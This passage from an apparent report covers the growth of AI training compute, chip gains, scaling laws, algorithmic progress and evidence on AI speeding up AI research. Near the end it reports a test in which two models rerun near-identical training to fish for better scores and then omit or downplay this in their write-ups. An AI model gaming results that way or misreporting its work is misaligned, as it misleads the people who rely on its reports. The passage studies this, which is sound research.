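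Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication, which combines large tables of numbers. Almost all of it can be divided among processors, so by Amdahl's law, adding processors speeds it up a great deal. It also makes good use of memory. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables takes about 2 billion operations on 2 million numbers, so a chip can use each number a thousand times.

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) explains why ordinary processors did this badly. They are good at complicated sequences of instructions, but they have to move intermediate results to and from memory through a narrow channel. A graphics processor has many simple arithmetic units that do the same thing to different data, which is what video games need. Researchers began using these chips for neural networks in the 2000s. The main methods were already old by then. Backpropagation, the procedure for working backwards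 through the layers, and networks designed for images were both in wide use by the late 1980s.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered AlexNet in a contest to label photographs. The correct label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. They had trained AlexNet for five to six days on two gaming cards that cost about $500 each.

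The same year, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. According to Hooker, another team solved the same task a year later with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors, although that team's own paper describes three machines. Either way, the second team used far less hardware. More training data had also become available. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, and nobody had such a collection in the 1980s.

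### Measuring training compute

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) drew attention to the trend by reporting that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012. It had doubled every 3.4 months, which is more than tenfold growth a year.

OpenAI estimated the computation in one of two ways. If a paper described the network fully, OpenAI counted the operations. For AlexNet, this means 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, times 2 operations per step, times 3 to cover the forward and backward passes, times 1.2 million images, times 90 rounds of training, which gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Otherwise, OpenAI multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed and the training time, and assumed that the chips ran at a third of their peak speed. For AlexNet's two cards, this also gives about 5 × 10¹⁷. OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of two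 or three.

The 3.4-month figure depended on about 15 systems. The last of them, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, was unusual because it learned by playing against itself and used most of its computation on those games. Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, only about 1,400 times as many as AlexNet. The estimates of 1,400 and 300,000 may differ because only the larger one counts the games. With the lower figure, the doubling time between the two programs is 5.8 months.

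Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, fitted exponential trends to the training compute of 123 systems. They found that it doubled every 21.3 months until 2010 and every 5.7 months after that. Compute doubled every 9.9 months in a separate group of much larger models, which big companies had been training since late 2015 with larger budgets than other developers had.

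This explains why earlier studies disagreed. A trend line from the small models of 2012 to the very large models of 2017 is very steep because it connects two different groups. A line that starts from a very large model is nearly flat, and one analyst had concluded that growth stalled after 2018. But Sevilla and colleagues chose by intuition which models counted as large and justified the choice afterwards. With only 16 large models, the slower growth among them could be noise.

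Epoch AI, which Sevilla directs, has since updated the work with several times as much data.

| Estimate | Models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Largest runs since 2012 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 1952 to 2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Ordinary models, 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Large models, 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |
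| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models, 2010 to 2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Five largest language models at each date, since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5-fold |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent range of four- to sixfold.

A few unusual models strongly affect these rates. In its 2024 analysis of the ten largest models at each date, Epoch AI found growth of 4.2-fold a year since 2018 without two versions of AlphaGo, and 3.3-fold with them. Over ten years, those rates differ by a factor of 11. But the general trend is consistent with the growth from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, growth of four- to fivefold a year implies that the largest model would take 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train by March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 2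 × 10²⁵.

The older data raise a question about Moravec's claim that AI researchers worked at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. OpenAI extended its analysis back to 1959 and found that the compute used by learning programs had doubled about every two years, with little sign of slowing during slumps in AI funding. Over thirty years, that rate gives a 30,000-fold increase. Some programs may have run for longer or on better machines than Moravec allowed for. However, OpenAI's early estimates could be off by a factor of ten, and Sevilla and colleagues had data on only 19 systems from before 2010.

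### Better chips, more chips and longer runs

Training compute is the product of price-performance, spending on hardware and the length of the run, so taking logarithms shows how much each contributes to its growth. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and price-performance 1.4-fold, better hardware accounts for ln(1.4) / ln(4.5), or 22 percent, of the growth.

Current figures lead to a similar result. Epoch AI calculates that the performance an average dollar buys has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, after inflation, and finds that the largest language models' training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Since compute has grown fivefold a year, the value of the hardware must have grown about 2.4-fold a year.

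| Part | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second per dollar | 1.49-fold | 25% |
| Dollars of hardware | 2.4-fold | 54% |
| Length of the run | 1.4-fold | 21% |

A developer that each year uses 2.4 times as much hardware for 1.4 times as long should pay about 3.4 times as much. This is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, although the periods do not match exactly. Roughly three quarters of the growth in training compute has therefore come from paying for more chips and using them for longer. With better price-performance alone, training compute would have grown about sevenfold in five years instead of 3,000-fold.

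The hardware share is uncertain. Epoch AI's range for price-performance growth, 36 to 66 percent a year, implies a share of 19 to 31 percent. The estimate also covers only three years. Price-performance rose by 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a doubling time for price-performance of 2.5 years since the early 2010s, which would lower the share to 17 percent.

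Epoch AI, however, multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. A chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long therefore shows no improvement, even though a developer who trains with the shorter numbers gets twice as many operations. For such a developer, hardware has contributed more than 25 percent.

The growth can also be divided by counting chips instead of dollars. For the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI found that chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* puts their shares of the growth at about 27, 40 and 33 percent, respectively.

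Training runs cannot keep getting longer, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. Suppose chips improve 1.35-fold a year and methods threefold, and a run is stuck with whatever was available when it began. For a run that has to finish by a fixed date, the useful computation is proportional to

*T* × e^(−*gT*)

where *T* is the length in years and *g* is ln(1.35 × 3), or about 1.4. This is largest when *T* = 1/*g*, which is 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach this length around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. If everything else stayed the same, training compute would then grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

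### How AI chips got faster

The price of AI computing has fallen much faster than the price of transistors, even by the slowest of these estimates, 1.32-fold a year. Nvidia's P100 cost $5,700 in 2016 and its H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, but the H100 did 17 times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI.

Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) reported that the speed of a single chip at running neural networks had increased 1,000-fold in ten years, and attributed a factor of only 2.5 to better manufacturing. Slides published by the National Academies extend the comparison to the B200, which is 5,000 times as fast as Nvidia's K20X of 2012.

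| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 | 41% |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 | 30% |
| Better manufacturing, from 28 nm to 4 nm | 3 | 13% |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 8% |
| More silicon | 2 | 8% |

A 32-bit number can take about 4 billion values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. Neural networks still work fairly well with 4-bit numbers because each result is a sum over many weights and the rounding errors partly cancel. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so halving the length roughly doubles a chip's speed. This source of growth is almost used up, since a length of 4 bits can be halved only twice more.

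The instructions that do more arithmetic run on specialised units. Nvidia's tensor cores, introduced in 2017, multiply two 4 × 4 tables of numbers and add a third. Each of the 16 results needs four multiplications, so one core does 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle. Because each instruction covers many steps, the chip uses less energy to read and interpret instructions.

Google went further with its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Lu (2017), in *AI, Native Supercomputing and the Revival of Moore's Law*, describes its main part as a grid of simple units that multiply and add numbers and pass them to their neighbours. Lu, who worked for an AI company, argued that one such machine could serve the whole field because all deep learning uses the same mathematics. That removes much of the old objection to specialised chips, that few applications sold enough of them to repay the cost of design.

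Nvidia's list overstates how much its chips have improved. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, criticise comparisons that count a 4-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one. They find that the speed of 16-bit arithmetic alone has doubled every 1.43 years, or grown 62 percent a year, compared with about 100 percent a year for Nvidia's 5,000-fold gain. The list's factor for skipping zeros also applies only when at least two of every four weights are zero.

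The list probably also understates how much Moore's law contributed. The B200 has about 30 times as many transistors as the K20X. Without the extra transistors, the chip would have had little room for the specialised units, so some of the gain that Nvidia credits to instructions also depended on manufacturing.

Memory has improved more slowly. Since 2016 Nvidia has placed stacks of fast memory beside its data-centre processors, with very wide connections between them, but Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory's data rate has doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At these rates, 16-bit arithmetic becomes about 130 times as fast in ten years and memory about 8 times as fast, so a program has to use each number it fetches from memory about 16 times as often to keep the chip busy.

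This is usually possible in training, but harder when a model is answering questions. To produce each word, the chip has to read all the model's weights from memory. If there are 100 billion weights of one byte each, a B200 needs about 12.5 milliseconds to read them and less than a twentieth of a millisecond to do the arithmetic. Companies therefore process many users' requests together, so that each weight is read once for all of them.

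### Scaling laws

Developers would not have paid for ever larger runs without some reason to expect better models. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI supplied one in 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many language models to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, and measured the error, which is lower when a model gives the correct token a higher probability. If the size of the model and the amount of text were well chosen, the error followed a power law:

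error ∝ 1 / compute^0.05

Ten times as much compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. Halving the error would take a million times as much compute. These gains are small, but they were consistent over a huge range of compute, so a developer could train small models and predict how well a far more expensive one would perform.

Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, the model should be over five times as large and be trained on less than twice as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. They attributed part of the difference to Kaplan's team not adjusting its training schedule to the amount of text.

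To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on more than four times as much text. It did better than Gopher on nearly every test.

One of their fitted formulas was:

error = 1.69 + 406 / *N*^0.34 + 411 / *D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens of text. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations. The constant 1.69 is the error that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla and to a model with ten times the compute.

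| | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Error from limited size | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Error from limited text | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Error that always remains | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.86 |

The total error falls by less than 4 percent, but the part that can be removed falls by 29 percent. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct token rises from 14.4 to 15.5 percent. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data in 2024 and found mistakes in these constants. With their corrected values, the total error falls by 2.7 percent and the removable part by about a third.

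Training compute is currently growing fivefold a year, so it increases tenfold every 17 months. If developers spent a constant amount and ran the hardware for the same time, a tenfold increase would take almost six years, with price-performance growing 1.49-fold a year.

### Lower error and greater ability

A scaling law predicts a model's average error over billions of tokens. Most of these tokens test spelling, grammar and common phrases, and few test whether the model can follow a proof or find a fault in a program. Two models with the same average error can therefore have different abilities. The error also measures how well a model imitates human text, including its mistakes, so a perfect score would not mean that the model reasoned better than the people who wrote the text.

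Small, steady gains can also have sudden effects. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, it completes the task 11 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it completes the task 60 percent of the time. An engineer who knows a model's error still can't tell which tasks are about to become possible.

Extra compute does not always produce a much better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some people suspected that xAI's methods lagged behind those of its competitors. Other companies had used much of their compute on experiments to find good methods before they committed to a large training run. A model's training compute does not include these experiments.

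Since 2024, developers have added two uses of compute that Kaplan's formula leaves out. One is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model does not have to imitate a person's solution, so it can learn methods that were not in its training text. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result.

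The other is inference compute, in the form of longer thinking. A language model does about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, however hard the question is, so it can't put extra work into a hard question if it has to answer at once. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it does about 10,000 times as much computation as for a single token, and each step can build on the ones before.

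OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, combined the two. It solved 74 percent of the problems on a difficult American school mathematics exam, compared with 12 percent for the company's earlier GPT-4o. When it tried each problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, it reached 83 percent. OpenAI found that accuracy rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the compute used, both in training and in answering questions. Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern in chess and weather forecasting.

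These additions have made a large difference. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. The faster rise shows that the computation used in a model's initial training on text is no longer a good measure of the total behind its abilities. Because the methods changed at the same time, the contribution of compute alone is unclear.

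Longer thinking also changes the economics, because a developer pays for training once but pays for inference with every question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Price of Progress* that test scores give a distorted picture because much of the improvement came from models that cost more to run. They also found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. At that pace, a system that costs ten times as much as a human worker would match the worker's cost in 12 to 17 months, compared with almost seven years if the price halved every two years. On a logarithmic scale, chips that improve 1.49-fold a year account for only 17 to 25 percent of the fall. Better methods, smaller models and lower profit margins could all have contributed to the rest.

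Hardware for inference is also improving by more than its gains in raw speed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks with software tools, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that seventy years of AI research had shown that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He wrote that researchers keep trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first but later holds the programs back. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and somebody overtakes them by using search or learning on a much larger scale. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and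 computer vision.

Sutton's lesson resembles Moravec's claim that with enough power anything will fly, but Sutton had better evidence, because large-scale learning had already won in several fields. Later language models have further supported his view. But his view leaves out some of the role of human design. Deep Blue's builders relied on advice from grandmasters, and Brooks replied to Sutton that image networks work well because people built into them the fact that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture.

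Hooker argues that a method can benefit from cheaper computing only if it suits the computers that are for sale. She uses the term "hardware lottery" to describe how an idea can win because it fits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. For decades, programs that followed logical rules had this advantage because they ran well on ordinary processors and in the programming languages that AI researchers used. Neural networks were at a disadvantage until the video game industry had funded the development of a graphics chip that happened to suit them.

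If Hooker is right, Sutton's history is partly a record of which methods the hardware allowed to grow. The design of modern language models supports her view. Earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time, and each step needed the result of the previous one, so extra processors helped little. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, processes all the words of a training text at once and so makes good use of a graphics processor. OpenAI lists it among important results that needed only modest compute, roughly 16 times as much as AlexNet.

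Hooker gives the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to recognise objects from different angles, as an example of an idea that may have lost out because of the available hardware. Its operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics processors and TPUs, which are optimised for matrix multiplication. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have done better on other hardware, and Hooker admits that such alternatives are hard to judge.

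She expected the problem to get worse as chips became more specialised. A new chip took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and it was worth developing only if people would use it for more than three years. Companies therefore design chips for methods that are already commercially successful. Hooker also doubted that making networks larger would keep producing worthwhile gains, noting that one image network had almost twice the parameters of its predecessor but was only about one percentage point more accurate. That doubt now looks mistaken, given how much language models have improved since 2020. Her point about unequal chances looks sounder, because a new method now has to compete with one for which companies have spent more than a decade designing chips.

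## 2012 to 2026: how much progress came from better methods instead of hardware

Researchers use the term algorithmic progress for improvements in methods that let developers train an equally good model with less compute. They measure it by choosing a level of performance and tracking how much compute developers need to reach it. If last year's method needed 100 units of compute and this year's needs 50, methods have become twice as efficient, regardless of any change in chips.

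### Reaching AlexNet's accuracy with less computation

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used AlexNet, a 2012 image-classification program, as their baseline. They retrained well-known networks from later years and counted the operations needed to train each one until its five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1 percent of pictures.

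By 2019, a network called EfficientNet needed one forty-fourth as many training operations as AlexNet, which means the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law with a two-year doubling gives an 11-fold improvement in hardware. Most of EfficientNet's saving came from needing 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures, and each pass took half as many operations.

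The exact figure depends on how the comparison is made. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and the gain would have been 30-fold if training had stopped there. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how much the weights change at each step, which often made the newer networks look two to four times as efficient.

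The rate differed for other targets. The compute required to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger image network, halved every 17 months. The compute required for translation fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months.

The dollar cost of training a network can fall much faster than the number of operations required. Entrants in a public contest cut the price of training a network to ResNet-50's accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, while the operations required had fallen only tenfold over several years. The rest of the saving came from better chips, cheaper rental and fuller use of each chip.

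This measure leaves out the first time a method reaches a new level of performance. Nobody knows how much compute an older method would have needed to match AlexNet, because no earlier method had matched it. Hernandez and Brown therefore think their figure underestimates overall progress.

Algorithms have also improved quickly outside neural networks. One benchmark tests software on planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft to assign to a route. On the same hardware, the software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, a gain of nearly 700,000-fold, compared with about 1,500-fold from Moore's law. The benchmark's designer ran a company that sold such software, so he had a reason to choose problems that showed large gains.

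### The estimate for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, could not retrain hundreds of language models. They collected published results for 231 of them, from 2012 to 2023, and fitted a scaling law that includes the date:

error = *A* / (*N* × e^(*at*))^*α* + *B* / (*D* × e^(*bt*))^*β*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text and *t* is the time in years. The rates *a* and *b* describe how quickly better methods make each parameter and each word of text more effective. A new model then performs like an older one that had more parameters and was trained on more text.

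On this estimate, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Compounded over nine years, the central figure makes methods about 7,400 times as efficient, while a halving time of 14.3 months gives about 190 times and one of 4.5 months gives about 17 million times.

The best-known figure from the study, a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, is extrapolated from a slightly faster rate. Ho and colleagues warn that their data do not directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same period. Multiplying the two gains gives a 22-billion-fold rise in what they call effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, slightly under two thirds of that growth came from physical compute. In a separate calculation, which averages how much each factor lowers the error, larger models and more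 text account for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement and better methods for 5 to 40 percent.

The effects of better methods and better hardware are hard to separate in data like these because developers adopted new methods and larger computers at the same time. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this overlap might cut the estimated gain from methods by a factor of about ten. The data also don't show how much of that gain came from better text and how much from better use of the same text.

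A cleaner test exists for programs that solve logic puzzles. In 2020 Johannes Fichte and colleagues ran solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999, and old solvers on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so software and hardware had contributed about equally over twenty years. For language models, the equivalent experiment would be to train a 2012 network with 2023 compute. That would cost as much as training a leading model, and the resulting model would have little practical use.

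### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They removed one improvement at a time from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings predicts a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, but together the changes gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested methods, the total stayed below 100-fold.

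Another small-scale test, a contest used by the AI company Prime Intellect, gives a similar impression. The goal is to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed error in as few steps as possible. The well-tuned baseline takes 3,290 steps and the latest record claim is 2,600, so better ways of adjusting the weights have saved 21 percent of the steps.

Gundlach and colleagues traced the missing gains to scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. Suppose the part of the error that training can remove is proportional to 1/*C*^*a* for an LSTM and 1/*C*^*b* for a transformer, where *C* is compute and *b* is larger than *a*. To match a transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM needs compute proportional to *C*^(*b*/*a*). The transformer's advantage is therefore:

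saving = constant × *C*^(*b*/*a* − 1)

The saving rises with *C*. In the experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy target and 29 times at a harder one. Extending the lines to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives much larger savings:

| Change in method | Estimated saving |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold |
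| Balancing model size and text as DeepMind advised in 2022 | 3.7-fold |
| Other improvements they counted | 2.6-fold |
| All together | 3,360-fold |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of the total improvement, measured logarithmically. At a tiny training budget of 10¹⁶ operations, all the improvements together may have reduced the computation needed by only a factor of 20. Moore's law gives a 32-fold improvement in ten years, so for someone training small models, hardware may have improved more than methods.

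Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with only about a sevenfold saving in compute. Their main formula uses the same exponents for every type of network, so it cannot detect an advantage that grows with compute. Versions they tried in which the exponents changed over time fitted almost as well.

The 352-fold saving is extrapolated from experiments whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters, about a ten-thousandth as many as leading models have had since 2020. Extrapolating that far turns a small error in either slope into a large error in the saving. Few people have tried to get the best out of large LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow their gap with transformers. The total is also lower than Ho and colleagues' figure by a factor of 6.5, which better data might explain. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that leading companies may keep their best methods secret,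 and estimates from published research may therefore miss them.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a measured rate of algorithmic progress can rise without any new invention. They consider a series of modern transformers, all built the same way, with each year's model trained on 4.1 times as much compute as the last. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year, while their efficiency relative to a plain transformer stays at a constant factor of two. The 63 percent growth comes entirely from using larger amounts of compute, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with scale.

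*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the same difference with a straight line:

capability = *k* × log(compute) + *b*

A method that raises *b* helps every developer equally, while one that raises *k* makes the line steeper and so helps most where compute is largest. When methods raise *k*, nobody can neatly divide past progress between methods and hardware, because each increased the gains from the other.

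### Can researchers replace computers?

Better methods also depend on hardware because researchers need training runs to test their ideas, and most ideas fail. Small runs take little computing power, but a method that works best at large scale may look ordinary or even harmful in a small test.

Economists therefore ask how well research labour can replace compute. They describe this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. A high value means that more researchers can make up for fewer experiments. A value of zero means that each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute and extra people achieve nothing without it. A standard formula is:

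research output = (½ × *L*^*r* + ½ × *K*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/*σ*

*L* is labour and *K* is compute for experiments, both set to 1 at the start. The table shows what happens when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity *σ* | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | unlimited |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
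| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At *σ* = 1 the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *K*, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas form. When *σ* is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research output, no matter how many researchers there are. If AI models could do the work of a million researchers, the result would depend mostly on which row of the table is correct.

The published estimates span nearly the whole range in the table. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found in their baseline model that labour and compute are strong substitutes. In a second version, they accounted for experiments at the scale of leading models needing more compute every year, so that a fixed supply allows fewer of them, and *σ* was close to zero. They had little data on research compute and wages. The choice between the two models depends on how often a researcher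 can learn what matters from a small experiment, which the data do not settle.

Some research tasks may hold up the rest even if compute is plentiful. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that all have to be done, some of which only people can do. AI can improve by doing its current tasks with less compute, or by taking over tasks from people. In a model like this, reducing the compute AI needs for its current tasks helps less and less while people still have to do the rest.

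A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, works through a simple case. Suppose a researcher spends half the day writing code and half on other work, and research needs the two in fixed proportion. If AI makes the coding instant, the researcher can spend the whole day on the other work. Output doubles, and no further improvement in coding can raise it.

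### AI models that help to build AI models

In 2026 outsiders got their first detailed look at whether AI was speeding up AI research. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers.

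The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

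Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of it, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where progress may be faster than in ordinary work.

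Estimates of progress also depend on whether they include unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Doubling overall progress would require much more than doubling research labour. Cotra (2026) sets out the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is at METR but did not work on the assessment.

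1. Progress comes from training compute and from better methods. Suppose each normally supplies half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. Methods then have to improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If compute normally supplies a third, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty in METR's result and uses a range of two to three.
2. Better methods come from labour and experiments. With the square-root formula and no extra compute for experiments, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four- to ninefold.
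3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour required keeps growing. Cotra's guess for the present is about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated their gain at about twelvefold, which is close, but people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. Cotra's result also depends heavily on her formula. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the rate at which methods improve, less than the 2.5- to 3-fold increase in her first step. If METR's estimate is about right and compute for experiments grew no faster than before, labour and compute must be fairly good substitutes.

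Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about compute. When AI makes researchers more productive, each experiment becomes more valuable, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to buy more compute for research. Using a model in which progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, he finds that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

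In a hypothetical company whose methods improve 2.5 times as fast, labour must have risen 5.3-fold if research compute stayed on its old trend. If the company instead has three times as much research compute as that trend would have given it, labour need only have risen 2.2-fold, and the extra compute accounts for 54 percent of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale.

Anthropic's total compute has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the company's spending on compute at $433 million in 2023 and almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Those figures include computers that serve customers, so they don't show how much went to research. How much credit AI deserves for the progress also depends partly on how credit is defined. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was also an indirect cause of the progress that came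 from that compute.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when AI doubles the rate of progress from its previous sustained best. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its policy, based more on expected future models and its overall rate of progress than on observations of current models.

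By contrast, Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind saw no significant acceleration. The company's internal measure of capability was rising steadily, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to guide or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, the company credited extra compute and investment. But in an interview reported by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the situation changed within weeks or he was using a looser standard. Neither came with an outside review like METR's at Anthropic.

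Direct tests show how far models were from doing the research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a training technique. The standard was a recent human-devised method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had not seen the paper on that method. Each got 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access.

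Sol's technique produced 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent when adjusted for its slower training. The technique seems to be copied from earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left them out.

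Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably knew the paper from their training data. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the published method, while Fable 5.1 tried the method but gave up after several poor results. Neither matched the original, so the models had difficulty carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise says that current models lack creativity and judgment.

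These failures are consistent with METR's estimate, because a model that cannot run a project can still write the code, start the experiments and collect the results for a person who chooses what to try. The test covers a single invention, and its models were weaker than those Anthropic was using internally by October. The result is still evidence against the idea that a company could already dismiss its researchers and let the models continue the work.

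### AI in chip design

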